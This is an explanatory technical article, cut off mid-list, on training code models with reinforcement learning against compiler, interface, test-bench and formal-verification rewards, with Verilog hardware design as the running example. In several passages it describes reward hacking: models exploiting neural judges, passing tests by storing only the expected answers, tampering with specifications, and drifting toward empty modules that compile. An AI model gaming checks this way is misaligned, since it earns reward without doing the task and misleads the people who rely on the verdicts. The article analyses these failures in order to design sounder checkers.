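# Compiler, Interface, Test-Bench and Formal Checks as Rewards for Training Code Models

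## Training a code model on the verdicts of software tools

A language model first learns to write code by imitation. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a huge collection of existing text and programs, after which its code looks right more often than it works. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on programs it writes itself. An automatic tool checks each program, and the training procedure turns the tool's verdict into a number, called the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring programs more likely. A *checker* is any automatic tool whose verdict contributes to the reward, such as a compiler, a set of tests, a circuit simulator or a program that searches for mathematical proofs.

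The general method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models, Lambert recalls that his group first planned to name it after "ground truth" rewards. The difference between "verifiable" and "ground truth" matters for code because a programming task has endlessly many correct programs, unlike an arithmetic problem, which has one right answer to compare against. A checker can accept a correct program that nobody wrote down beforehand.

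### From a prompt to an update

Suppose the prompt asks for a small circuit that counts. One step of training runs like this:

1. The model writes several programs for the same prompt. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ. Each attempt is a *rollout*.
2. The checker runs on every rollout and returns a verdict.
3. A fixed rule converts the verdict into a reward. *ExecuCritic* (2026) uses the plainest one: 1 if the program passes every hidden test, 0 otherwise.
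4. The training algorithm works out how much better or worse each rollout scored than the other attempts at the same prompt. This is the rollout's *advantage*.
5. The algorithm changes the model's weights a little, so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so.

Then the loop starts again with fresh prompts and the changed model.

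Step 4 needs a yardstick for what counts as a good score on this particular prompt. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets it by training a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and used the average score of the group instead. The result is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and its advantage formula is short:

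Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation run over all the rollouts for that prompt.

Shi and Gao (2025), in *EARL*, used groups of six rollouts to train a model for circuit design. If two rollouts in such a group pass and four fail, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.33 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.41 and each failing one gets −0.71. If only one rollout passed, it would get +2.24 and each failing one −0.45, so the update reinforces a passing rollout more strongly when fewer rollouts in the group pass.

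If all six rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every numerator is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens when all six pass. Strictly, the standard deviation is also zero and the formula divides zero by zero, which is why Shi and Gao exclude such groups from training. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a particular problem on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the current model. Such groups can be common. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, every rollout will fail in about 74% of groups of six and about 44% of groups of sixteen. With 64 rollouts, the number used in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, the figure drops to 4%, but each group takes roughly ten times as much compute as a group of six.

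Adding the same constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages the formula gives. Training therefore depends only on how rewards differ between attempts at the same prompt.

GRPO also limits the update in two ways, because the model is learning from a small, noisy sample of its own output. For each token, it divides the probability under the new weights by the probability under the weights that produced the rollout. Once that ratio leaves a set band around 1, moving it farther from 1 no longer improves the objective. It also adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

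*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a first training run of 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts, or rollouts, per question. That is 512 attempts per step and more than five million in total, across mathematics, code and logic. People could not grade that many, so a usable checker has to run fast and unattended.

In step 5, the verdict applies to the whole program, and in basic GRPO every token receives the same advantage. If a circuit fails because of a single wrong comparison, the update also makes its correct list of inputs and outputs less likely. Much of this effect cancels out, since the same list appears in rollouts that pass. Shi and Gao tried to do better by updating only the roughly one-fifth of each program's tokens about which the model was most uncertain. The evidence that this helps is thin. On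 one set of 143 machine-written problems, the model solved 72.9% on the first try with this change and 72.7% when every token was updated.

### A circuit in a few lines of Verilog

Hardware design brings all the kinds of checker together, because chip engineers already compile, simulate and formally verify their work as a matter of routine. Verilog, which dates from 1984, is one of the standard languages for it. Designers mostly use it at the register-transfer level (RTL), where the text describes a circuit's registers and the logic between them. This is a complete design:

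```
module counter (
  input            clk,
  input            reset,
  output reg [3:0] count,
  output           full
);
  assign full = (count == 4'd15);

  always @(posedge clk)
    if (reset) count <= 4'd0;
    else       count <= count + 4'd1;
endmodule
```

A *module* is a named block of circuitry, and its *ports* are the wires that connect it to the outside. This one has two input and two output ports. The notation `[3:0]` makes `count` four bits wide, so it can hold the numbers 0 to 15. The *clock*, `clk`, is a signal that switches between 0 and 1 at a steady rate and synchronizes the parts of a circuit. The *reset* returns the circuit to a known state.

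The `assign` line describes a *combinational* circuit, whose output depends only on its present inputs. Here, `full` is 1 exactly when `count` is 15. The `always` block describes a *sequential* circuit, which has memory. On each rising edge of the clock, `count` goes to 0 if `reset` is on and otherwise goes up by one. After 15 it wraps round to 0, since 16 does not fit in four bits.

Several tools can check Verilog code, and each catches different mistakes. *Compilation* translates the source into a form a computer can execute, and it fails on errors such as a missing semicolon or an undeclared signal. *Simulation* runs the compiled design on chosen inputs. The documentation of Icarus Verilog, an open-source simulator, describes the process as compiling and running a program, with the design and the code that exercises it compiled together. *Synthesis* turns the design into a netlist, a description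 made only of elementary components such as gates and flip-flops (one-bit memories). Some legal Verilog has no counterpart in hardware, such as a command that prints text to the screen or an instruction to wait five time units, so a design can simulate correctly and still be impossible to build.

*Formal verification* uses proof instead of trial runs. One common form, the *equivalence check*, either proves that two designs give the same outputs for all allowed inputs or produces an input on which they differ. Shi and Gao based their reward on compilation, then a comparison of module name and ports, then an equivalence check.

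### What a checker compares the program with

Every checker tests a program against a *specification*, a statement in ordinary language or in logic of what the program must do. "A four-bit counter with a reset and a signal that marks the highest value" is a loose specification in ordinary language, because it leaves open when the reset takes effect. It allows both the module above, which waits for the next clock edge to reset, and the counter in Fandom's *Icarus Verilog*, a user guide, which goes to zero as soon as the reset signal rises.

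*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses specifications written as logical conditions that must hold before and after the program runs. A program verifier breaks the program and its specification into *proof obligations*, which are separate logical statements, and accepts the program only if it can prove all of them.

Most training setups use something more concrete than either. A *reference design* is an implementation treated as correct, and the checker compares new designs with it. A *test bench* feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and checks the outputs, taking the place of whatever would surround the circuit in use. Engineers usually write the test bench in Verilog too, but rarely build it as hardware. Unit tests do the same job in software by calling a function with known inputs and comparing the results with expected ones.

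Any of these checks can give the wrong verdict. A *false positive* is a wrong program that the checker accepts. Suppose a test bench resets the counter and runs it for ten clock ticks. A design that raises `full` at 14 instead of 15 passes because the count never reaches 14. A *false negative* is a correct program that the checker rejects. If the reference design resets immediately, an equivalence check will find an input on which the module above behaves differently and reject the module, although the English sentence allows both designs.

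GRPO trains the model on such errors. In the group of six from earlier, if one of the two passing rollouts is a false positive, it receives the same weight of +1.41 as the correct program. A test bench that wrongly passes all six doesn't push the model in any direction, because it doesn't separate one rollout from the others, but one that wrongly passes a single rollout and fails the other five pushes the model toward that mistake with a weight of +2.24.

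### Counting successes: pass@k

Researchers usually report how good a code model is as *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. The obvious way to measure it is to make k attempts at each task and see whether any succeeds, but that gives a noisy estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew n = 200 attempts per task, counted the number c that passed the tests, and averaged this quantity over the tasks:

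pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all selections of k attempts that contain no passing attempt. With 10 attempts, 2 of them passing, and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. Using the 20% success rate directly, as 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵, gives 0.67, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred attempts per problem. This gap largely explains why reinforcement learning on code works, because for many problems the model could already produce a passing program but seldom did so on the first try. Lambert describes this kind of training as making the model do reliably what it could previously do only occasionally.

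Pass@k counts a program as correct if it passes the benchmark's checks, so it can include programs with errors that those checks miss. On a small benchmark, a few problems can also change the score by many points. Shi and Gao report a pass@5 of 68.9% for working designs on RTLLM, a Verilog benchmark, 14.7 points ahead of the best earlier model trained by reinforcement learning. RTLLM has 29 designs, so the lead amounts to about four of them. Shi and Gao also drew only five attempts per design. With n = k = 5, the formula just counts the designs where at least one attempt passed, which is the noisy estimate that Chen and colleagues set out to avoid.

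### How execution rewards came into use

Reinforcement learning on program output is older than large language models, but the early systems wrote in small special-purpose languages. For general-purpose code, researchers long scored a program by how closely its text resembled a known solution. Chen and colleagues found that these scores overlapped heavily between correct and incorrect programs, so they could not reliably distinguish programs that worked from those that failed.

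In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) used test results as rewards to train a pretrained model that wrote Python. The reward had four levels: −1.0 for a program that did not compile, −0.6 for one that crashed, −0.3 for one that failed any test and +1.0 for one that passed them all. They also trained a second network to predict which of these outcomes a program would have, and used its predictions to give the model feedback on individual tokens. On APPS, a collection of programming problems up to competition level, the model scored a little over 2% pass@1 and over 20% pass@1000, which looks modest now.

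PPOCoder, introduced by Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the same four levels and extended the approach to several programming languages. It also rewarded structural resemblance to a reference solution, because test results alone were too sparse to guide the model. For tasks without tests, the execution part of the reward was just +1 for compiling and −1 for not compiling, so a program that compiled but did the wrong thing still received +1. Other groups built similar systems. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) lists CompCoder (2022), which also used PPO, and RLTF (2023), which used the compiler's error messages and their locations in the code to give finer-grained feedback.

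The method spread after DeepSeek published its reasoning model in January 2025. For competition programming problems, *DeepSeek-R1* describes a reward from a compiler and a prepared set of test cases. DeepSeek's researchers avoided using a neural network as the judge on reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs. This is called *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025.

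By 2026 execution rewards were common practice. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than fifty papers and concluded that execution is the most faithful reward for writing code from a description wherever a compiler or tests can supply it. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes about 800,000 software tasks with automatic checks, in more than nine programming languages. For its shorter exercises, the team had models write the unit tests too, and kept the tests on which independently generated solutions agreed most. This selection would not catch a misreading of the task shared by most of those solutions.

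### The reward and the program the user wants

Lambert illustrates the unit-test reward with a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. Three tests check the results for 0, 1 and 10, and a function that passes all three earns a reward of 1, even if it only stores those three answers and returns zero for everything else. The solution Lambert prints is mathematically correct but slow, which the tests don't detect. It computes each number by calling itself twice, so it takes about 40 billion calls to reach the fiftieth. *RLPF* (2026) observes that rewards for code mostly separate correct programs from incorrect ones and leave efficiency for evaluation after training. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) makes the same observation and adds that running times on small tests are too noisy to use as a reward without further care.

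A program can pass the tools' checks and earn a high reward without being the correct program the user wants. Adding tests reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a test suite covers only some of the possible inputs. Ma and colleagues use program verifiers for this reason. A proof covers every input, but it shows only that the program meets its written specification. A model in training can gain reward by tampering with the specification too, unless the checker confirms that it is unchanged. How reliably a high reward indicates a correct program therefore depends on the task, on each checker and on what the model can exploit.

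## Getting a specification and a reference design that can be trusted

Every checker compares programs with something that a person or a model wrote earlier, such as a description, a reference design or a list of expected outputs. If that is wrong, a stricter checker can reject more correct programs. Suppose the reference for the four-bit counter raises `full` at 14 instead of 15. A test bench that runs for only ten clock ticks will accept a correct counter, but an equivalence check will always find the difference and reject it.

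The test benches of VerilogEval, a widely used set of 156 Verilog problems, get their expected outputs by simulating the reference design, according to *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026). A bug in the reference can therefore make the test's expected outputs wrong. *EvolVE* (2026) lists several VerilogEval references with undefined or undriven outputs and reports that flaws in the benchmark often penalized correct designs. The EvolVE team worked with chip engineers to correct the problems.

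In other tasks, the description and the test bench disagree. One RTLLM description names the module `freq_diveven`. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) points out that the test bench requires the name `freq_divbyeven` and a circuit that divides the clock frequency by six, a number missing from the description. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) found VerilogEval problems whose test bench requires a module named `TopModule`, although the description gives no name.

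If every rollout fails a faulty task, the task only wastes compute. It does more damage when some rollouts pass by luck, because training then reinforces guesses that happened to match the reference.

### CodeV-R1's round trip

GitHub holds plenty of Verilog, but little of it comes with a description good enough to rebuild the design from. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-CodeV-R1*, therefore worked backwards from code to description, and then forwards again to check the result:

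1. They collected Verilog from GitHub and had one model, DeepSeek-V3, write a problem description for each piece of code.
2. They gave only the description to another model, DeepSeek-R1, which wrote its reasoning and a new design. This produced about 150,000 examples.
3. They removed examples that two smaller models could already solve, along with originals that would not synthesize and examples that resembled benchmark problems. The remaining 87,000 or so served for imitation training.
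4. They simulated the new design and the GitHub original on the same random inputs. If any output differed, they discarded the pair. Otherwise they kept the description, with the GitHub code as its reference design.
5. They dropped the problems that the model from step 3 solved in all five attempts, which left about 3,100 for reinforcement learning.

*VeriLadder* (2026), a later paper on Verilog datasets, points out that the 87,000 imitation examples never went through the comparison in step 4. This matters less than it may seem, because imitation training teaches the model to produce DeepSeek-R1's design from the description, without using the GitHub code. A description that misrepresents the GitHub code does no harm if DeepSeek-R1's design fits the description, although nobody checked that it does.

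In reinforcement learning the reward depends on the GitHub code, so a mismatch between the description and the code is serious. The difficulty filter in step 3 makes mismatches more common, because the smaller models will fail to reproduce code that doesn't fit its description, however capable they are, and the filter will keep the example as a hard problem. Zhu and colleagues print one such mismatch. The GitHub file was an empty module named `div_unsigned`, with ports and some comments left by a design tool but no logic. DeepSeek-V3 described it as a complete 32-bit divider with an 11-stage pipeline. Any working divider behaves differently from an empty module, so step 4 should catch this case.

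### What agreement between the two designs proves

Zhu and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Call the original design Y, its description X and the rebuilt design Y′, and count designs that behave identically as the same design. The second model sees only X, so whatever Y′ reveals about Y must have come through X. In the notation of information theory:

I(Y; Y′) ≤ I(Y; X) ≤ H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about which design Y is, and I is how much of that uncertainty is removed by knowing the other item. If the rebuilt design Y′ always matches the original, knowing Y′ removes all of it. The left side then equals H(Y), so the middle term does too, and the description must identify the original completely.

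A description can identify a design and still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues give a counterexample in which the first model describes every adder as a multiplier and every multiplier as an adder, and the second model reverses the swap. Every round trip then returns the original design, even though every description is false. To exclude this case, the theorem assumes that whenever either model gives an answer with certainty, the answer is correct. Much of the theorem's guarantee comes from this assumption, because it rules out consistent mistakes in advance.

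Real models can share mistakes, and these two are closely related because DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3. The theorem also requires agreement with certainty, but the pipeline samples only one new design per description and compares it by simulation, which can miss differences.

Shared habits are probably a more common problem than shared errors. Suppose the description of a counter from GitHub mentions "a reset" but not its timing. DeepSeek-R1 may choose the same timing as the original code because most Verilog examples use it. The pair then passes, and the reference rejects designs that use a different timing, even though they also fit the description. Agreement shows that one strong model can recover the design from the description, but not that the description rules out every other design.

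VeriThoughts, another dataset that *VeriLadder* covers, makes the same round trip but compares the designs with a formal check over 50 clock cycles. This check can expose differences that random inputs miss, but it still can't expose a misreading that both models share. The round trip also discards every problem that DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve, which removes the hardest sound problems along with the broken ones.

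### Training against references nobody verified

To test whether the comparison helped, Zhu and colleagues built another training set without it, with 14,000 problems and DeepSeek-R1's own designs as the references. They started from the same model, kept the same training settings, and again selected problems that the smaller models failed. The average reward stayed clearly lower throughout training than with the 3,100 verified problems. They concluded that accurate references are critical for reinforcement learning.

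The result fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it. Each run was scored against its own references, and a wrong reference causes correct designs to be rejected, which lowers the reward curve whatever the model is learning. The two sets also differed in difficulty. The verified set contained only problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved, while the other included problems where its design did not match the original, some of which were probably just harder. Zhu and colleagues report no benchmark scores for the model trained on unverified references, and they considered repeated runs too expensive. The experiment shows that unverified references give a lower training reward, but finding out whether they also give a worse model would require a test on problems outside both training sets.

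### Writing the whole task with a model

Shi and Gao had GPT-4 write the description, the Verilog and the test bench for each task from scratch, varying the difficulty, the type of circuit and the style of the description. A sample had to pass three filters: the code compiled, it passed its own test bench, and another language model judged its behavior correct. Running the code against the test bench catches errors that appear in only one of the two. If GPT-4 got the circuit's intended behavior wrong, however, the code and the test bench can contain the same error, and only the grading model can catch it. The reward relies on the same dataset, so an error that passes all three filters can end up in the reference design used for the equivalence check.

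*ChipSeek* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) took Verilog from online repositories and had GPT-5 write the test benches. It kept a design and its test bench only if the design passed, and used 8,453 samples for reinforcement learning. The prompt asks for at least ten test cases and shows GPT-5 both the description and the code, so GPT-5 can take the expected outputs from the code, even where the code is wrong. The filter would also keep a test bench that prints "Design passed" for every circuit, because it only checks that the paired design passes.

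iCoder, a model for circuit design and graphics-processor code, came out of a pipeline that deals with this weakness. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive AI-Led Development of Frontier Industrial Coding Model*, let an AI agent build a pool of 55,462 tasks, 34,972 of them in RTL, under rules that human experts had set. The agent made some tasks by changing an existing design in a stated way and then deriving a new description and test from the same change. The new design had to pass the new test, and the old design had to fail it. Suppose the change makes the counter return to 0 after 9. A test bench that runs for eight ticks after a reset can't tell the new counter from the old one, so the old one passes and the task is out.

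In early trials of the pipeline, a model compressing a specification often dropped the rules for reset, timing or state transitions. A reader would assume these details, but a checker needs them stated. To address this, the agent extracted the ports from the code mechanically and kept the clock and reset rules as explicit parts of every task.

### Wrong references in software datasets

Software has far more public data than hardware, and researchers have measured the errors in it more often. *X-Coder* (2026) manually checked 150 programming tasks from a set in which models produced the problems, solutions and tests. Of these tasks, 90.0% were well defined and 87.3% had a correct reference solution. With a sample this small, the true share of wrong solutions could be anywhere from about 8% to 19%. The expected outputs, which the pipeline chose by vote, were also right in 87.3% of cases. Most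 of the wrong ones were empty outputs, which a simple filter could remove.

Solutions written by people contain errors too. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* generated extra tests for a public collection of competition problems. On one problem, the pass rate of solutions labeled correct fell by 7.33 percentage points, and manual inspection showed that the new test was valid and the solutions had real bugs. On other problems, the new tests were wrong because they used inputs that the problem statement ruled out. A failed test therefore doesn't show whether the test or the solution is wrong.

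Even a correct reference solution can stop passing its tests when software changes. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected benchmark of scientific programming, ran every reference solution against its own tests and found wrong answers, tolerances that were too tight and grading that depended on random numbers. In five subproblems, the expected values changed only because the same code gives different results with current software.

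The most informative measurement comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which looked for tests that reject correct fixes in SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from GitHub. In each task, a model is given a code repository and a problem report, and is rewarded if its fix passes hidden tests that came with the real fix. SWE-Gym admits a task if the reference fix passes the tests and the original code fails them, which is essentially iCoder's rule. For the study, two AI models examined each test condition. Where either flagged a problem, coding agents wrote alternative fixes that followed the report and ran the tests on them. In 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%), the tests rejected an alternative that the models judged reasonable. About half of these cases involved behavior that the report never requested. Two of the researchers reviewed 45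 suspect conditions and agreed that for 33 of them, neither the report nor the repository determined the required behavior.

Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, which removes many flawed ones. In one sample of SWE-Gym, 74% of the never-solved tasks had a flawed test, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. But this filter keeps the flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved, and they supplied a fifth of the groups from which GRPO learned.

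Zhang and colleagues then ran the kind of comparison that the CodeV-R1 experiment lacked. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs per set, and tested it on other repositories. Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 points higher on one benchmark and 2.7 higher on another. Dropping the never-solved tasks gave no such gain. The improvement is modest, but the two sets shared 314 tasks, and the original set had already been partly cleaned.

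A specification in formal logic can also be incomplete. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) examines 14 faulty samples from a dataset in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In 12 of them, the conditions on the result were too weak to determine what the program should do. One sample did not specify the length of the output array.

### Accepting a task into the training set

DeepCoder, a public training set for competition programming, has a simple entry rule, which *CodeScaler* (2026) summarizes: the official solution must pass every test, there must be at least five tests, and duplicates go. That is a reasonable minimum. The failures above call for a longer procedure:

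1. **Fix the interface and timing.** Extract module names, ports and widths from the reference with a tool. State the clock, reset and delay rules in the description, and confirm that the checker uses the same names.
2. **Run the reference through the complete checker.** Do this several times, with the software versions that training will use. Reject the task if the verdict ever changes.
3. **Run designs that should fail.** Try an empty module, the design from which the task came, and the reference with a deliberate bug. The checker must reject all of them.
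4. **Rebuild the design from the description alone.** Use a model from a different developer, and don't show it the reference or the tests.
5. **Investigate disagreements.** Find an input on which the two designs differ and ask whether the description settles the right output. If it does, correct whichever design is wrong. If it doesn't, add the missing requirement or make the checker accept both. In SWE-Gym, one added sentence took a task from zero passes in eight attempts to seven.
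6. **Repeat the checks after every correction.** A change to the description can invalidate the tests, and the reverse.
7. **Have people read a random sample of the accepted tasks.** Record the share with errors, and include tasks that the model sometimes solves as well as those it never does.

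## Compiler and interface checks

The checks that take the least compute to run on a rollout need no test inputs, because they only examine the program's text and structure. They do several separate jobs, though people often sum them up as "it compiles".

*Parsing* checks that the text follows the language's grammar. It doesn't look up names, so a file can parse even if it uses a module that doesn't exist.

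During *elaboration*, the compiler assembles the design by finding every module used, connecting the ports and working out the widths. An undefined module is normally an error, according to Icarus Verilog's *iverilog Command Line Flags*, but the `-i` flag makes the compiler skip the missing part. A reward should not use that flag, because incomplete designs would then pass. Elaboration can also miss misspelled connections, because in certain places Verilog creates a one-bit wire for any undeclared name, and the new wire may connect to nothing else. This is legal, and *Errors and Warnings*, from the manual of Verilator, another open-source simulator, lists it only as a warning.

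*Width checking* compares the number of bits on the two sides of an assignment or connection. Verilog allows the widths to differ, and drops the extra bits or fills in the missing ones.

*Synthesis* shows that the design can become hardware, but it may not be the hardware the designer wanted. Even an empty module synthesizes. If a combinational block leaves a signal unassigned in some case, the circuit must hold the old value, so the tool adds a memory element called a latch. Verilator warns about this, but the design still synthesizes.

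An *interface check* compares the module's name and its ports, including their directions and widths, with those the task requires.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Closest software counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text follows the grammar | Syntax check |
| Elaboration | Every module used exists and can be connected | Resolving imports and linking |
| Width checking | Connected signals have equal widths | Type checker |
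| Synthesis | A tool can turn the design into hardware | Compiling for the target processor |
| Interface check | Other code can connect to the module as planned | Comparing a function's signature |

Python checks only syntax before a program runs, so a wrong function name or argument type causes an error only during the tests. A Java or Rust compiler also checks names and types.

A failure can come from the tool's settings rather than the program. Icarus has a flag for the language version, so code that uses newer features can compile under one setting and fail under another. Yang and colleagues encountered this while training iCoder, when a mismatched simulator version changed which constructs one benchmark could use. They recorded such cases as having no verdict.

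### Three versions of the counter

Suppose that three rollouts for the four-port counter from the introduction differ only in these lines:

```
// A: correct
output reg [3:0] count,
assign full = (count == 4'd15);

// B: count is one bit too narrow
output reg [2:0] count,
assign full = (count == 4'd15);

// C: full rises too early
output reg [3:0] count,
assign full = (count == 4'd14);
```

B counts from 0 to 7 and starts again, so `full` never rises. C counts correctly but raises `full` one tick early.

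| Check | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing and elaboration | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Verilator's width warnings | None | Warning | None |
| Synthesis | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Interface check | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Test bench that counts to 15 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The tools' documentation and output confirm that B's mistake may produce only a warning. Debian's *t_inst_overwide_bad.out*, an output file from Verilator's tests, shows a warning for a 22-bit port with a 73-bit connection. The stricter interface check rejects B.

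If the same mistake is inside the module, the interface check misses it. Suppose `count` is four bits wide, but the design computes its next value on a three-bit wire. The ports are right, but the counter still wraps after 7. Icarus Verilog's `-Wall` option turns on eight kinds of warning, none of which covers an assignment between different widths, so a reward that relies on Icarus would probably miss this mistake until simulation. Verilator does warn about such assignments.

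A width warning can help explain why a design failed, but it is weak evidence that the design is wrong, so rejecting every program with one would go too far. Embecosm, a software company, got 78 of these warnings from 23 files of one existing hardware design. Its guide calls width mismatches a potent source of bugs, but adds that engineers would normally review the warnings and then ignore them.

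None of the compiler and interface checks catches C. Its text, widths and ports are all valid, and the requirement that `full` wait for 15 appears only in the specification.

### Why the interface check comes before simulation

A test bench contains a line that creates a copy of the design and connects wires to it:

```
counter dut (.clk(clk), .reset(reset), .count(count), .full(full));
```

If the model names its module `counter4`, the compiler cannot find `counter` and stops. If it names the reset port `rst`, the compiler cannot find `reset`, which Verilator lists as a separate error. Neither design is simulated. If the training script records only pass or fail, a working counter with one wrong name gets the same zero as a counter that never counts. Someone reading the training log could then conclude that the model can't design counters, when its only mistake was the name.

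Other mismatches do reach simulation. If the model adds an input called `enable`, which must be 1 for the counter to run, the test bench leaves it unconnected. Both tools treat an unconnected input as a warning, so the simulation runs, but the counter stays at 0. Some test benches connect ports by position instead of by name. If the design lists `reset` before `clk`, its reset port receives the clock, and the tools give no width warning because both ports are one bit wide. For these test benches, the interface check must also compare port order.

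The interface check should run on the elaborated design where possible. A port declared as `[WIDTH-1:0]` is four bits wide if `WIDTH` is 4, which a simple text comparison would miss. Shi and Gao check the interface after compilation and give some credit for a partial match. Yang and colleagues checked interfaces before compilation when they built iCoder's training tasks, so that they could discard bad candidates without compiling them.

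Penalizing a model for an interface failure is fair only if the prompt gave the required names. Some VerilogEval problems never mention `TopModule`, so the check would penalize the model for not guessing that name.

### What the syntax reward added in ChipSeek

Chen and colleagues measured what each reward contributed to *ChipSeek* by training the model with one reward removed at a time. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and tested on RTLLM v2.0. With all rewards, 91.36% of programs compiled, 71.36% passed their test bench and 70.91% synthesized. The table gives the change in percentage points when each reward was removed.

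| Reward removed | Compiled | Passed test bench (pass@1) | Synthesized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | −7.27 | −10.00 | −10.23 |
| Syntax (compiles) | −2.73 | −0.45 | −0.68 |
| Function (passes test bench) | −0.91 | −14.31 | −14.55 |
| Synthesis | +0.45 | −0.22 | −3.18 |

The middle measure is pass@5 in the paper's text but pass@1 in its table. Pass@1 fits better because the paper elsewhere reports a pass@5 of 84.1% for the same model.

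The percentages match a total of 440 programs, ten for each of 44 designs. If that is the total, 12 fewer programs compiled and two fewer worked without the syntax reward. A difference of two could easily be chance, and the paper gives only one result per setting. Without the functional reward, 63 fewer programs worked, although almost as many compiled as before.

The syntax reward adds little because the functional reward already covers it. A program that doesn't compile can't pass a test bench, so it already scores below the working programs in its group. The syntax reward only adds a distinction between wrong programs that compile and wrong programs that don't. The model also had little left to learn about syntax, since 79.5% of its programs for this benchmark already compiled after imitation training.

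The experiment is also limited because ChipSeek lowers the weight of the syntax reward as more programs compile. The weight would be about 0.2 at a compile rate of 80%. Removing a reward that already had little weight doesn't show what a heavily weighted one would do, or what would happen with a model that rarely writes valid Verilog.

The output-format reward mattered far more. It requires the model to put its reasoning and answer in separate, marked parts of the response. Chen and colleagues say that it makes the reasoning more stable. A simpler explanation is that a script has to find the code before any tool can check it, so a correct design in the wrong place counts as a failure. The compile rate fell by 7.27 points, which suggests that misplaced code explains part of the loss, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

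The synthesis reward mainly helped designs synthesize. In training, only designs that passed simulation went on to synthesis. If the final test worked the same way, two working designs failed to synthesize with the reward and 15 failed without it. Those 15 would pass a test bench but could not become hardware, which is a good reason to keep the check even though it barely changes pass@1.

### Whether compiling should earn a reward

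Rewarding a model for writing code that compiles is easiest to justify when the starting model is weak. In the ChipSeek tests, only 36.4% of CodeLlama's programs and 33.8% of CodeQwen's compiled before any Verilog training. If no rollout in a group works, a purely functional reward gives the model nothing to learn from, while a syntax reward still favors valid Verilog.

Compiling takes much less compute than simulating or synthesizing, so it makes sense to compile first and stop if that fails. Chen and colleagues cut the time spent calculating rewards by 93.5% by stopping at the first failure and running the tools in parallel. This is the other common argument for rewarding compilation, but stopping early saves just as much without a reward for passing, since a program that fails to compile and one that fails in simulation can both score 0.

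Yang and colleagues argue against rewarding Verilog code for compiling. In their view, compiling is no evidence of progress toward the right behavior, so iCoder earns 1 for a design that the test explicitly confirms and 0 for any other design the test judges. Candidate C compiles, and so does an empty module with the right ports. Suppose none of six rollouts works and four of them compile. With a reward for compiling, each of the four gets an advantage of +0.71, however small the reward is, and the update makes empty modules more likely as well as near misses. Over many steps, the model can settle on code that compiles but doesn't work.

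The same team does reward compilation in iCoder's other domain, GPU code. There, a program that compiles but gives wrong results earns 0.2, and one that doesn't compile earns 0.05. They explain that speed provides a natural scale of quality for GPU code, while Verilog tests have no such scale. That justifies ranking correct programs by speed, but it doesn't explain why compiling counts as progress in one language but not the other. They report no experiment comparing the two kinds of reward on Verilog.

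The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks, because it depends on the starting model. Before the reinforcement learning stage, 92.5% of iCoder's RTLLM programs already had valid syntax, which left little for a syntax reward to improve. Other recent models are similar. The model that Shi and Gao trained produced a compiling program within five attempts for every RTLLM design, including those it never solved. For models like these, the compiler is best used as a filter, with no separate reward for compiling. A syntax reward makes more sense for a model that mostly writes invalid code, though imitation training, which raised CodeLlama's compile rate to 78.2%, may fix that problem first.

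### Rewarding code that resembles the reference

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) looked for a richer signal in the code's structure. In *Large Language Model for Verilog Generation with Code-Structure-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a model called VeriSeek to write designs whose structure resembles that of a reference. The method needs no test bench, and about 800 pairs of descriptions and designs were enough for training.

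A plain comparison of the text would fail because the order of many Verilog statements doesn't matter. All the parts of a circuit run at once, so two modules can list the same blocks in a different order and behave identically. VeriSeek therefore compares abstract syntax trees (ASTs), which show how the parts of a program nest inside each other. It first removes all variable names and constants, then scores two trees from the top down:

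1. Two nodes of different types score 0.
2. Two nodes of the same type with no children score 1.
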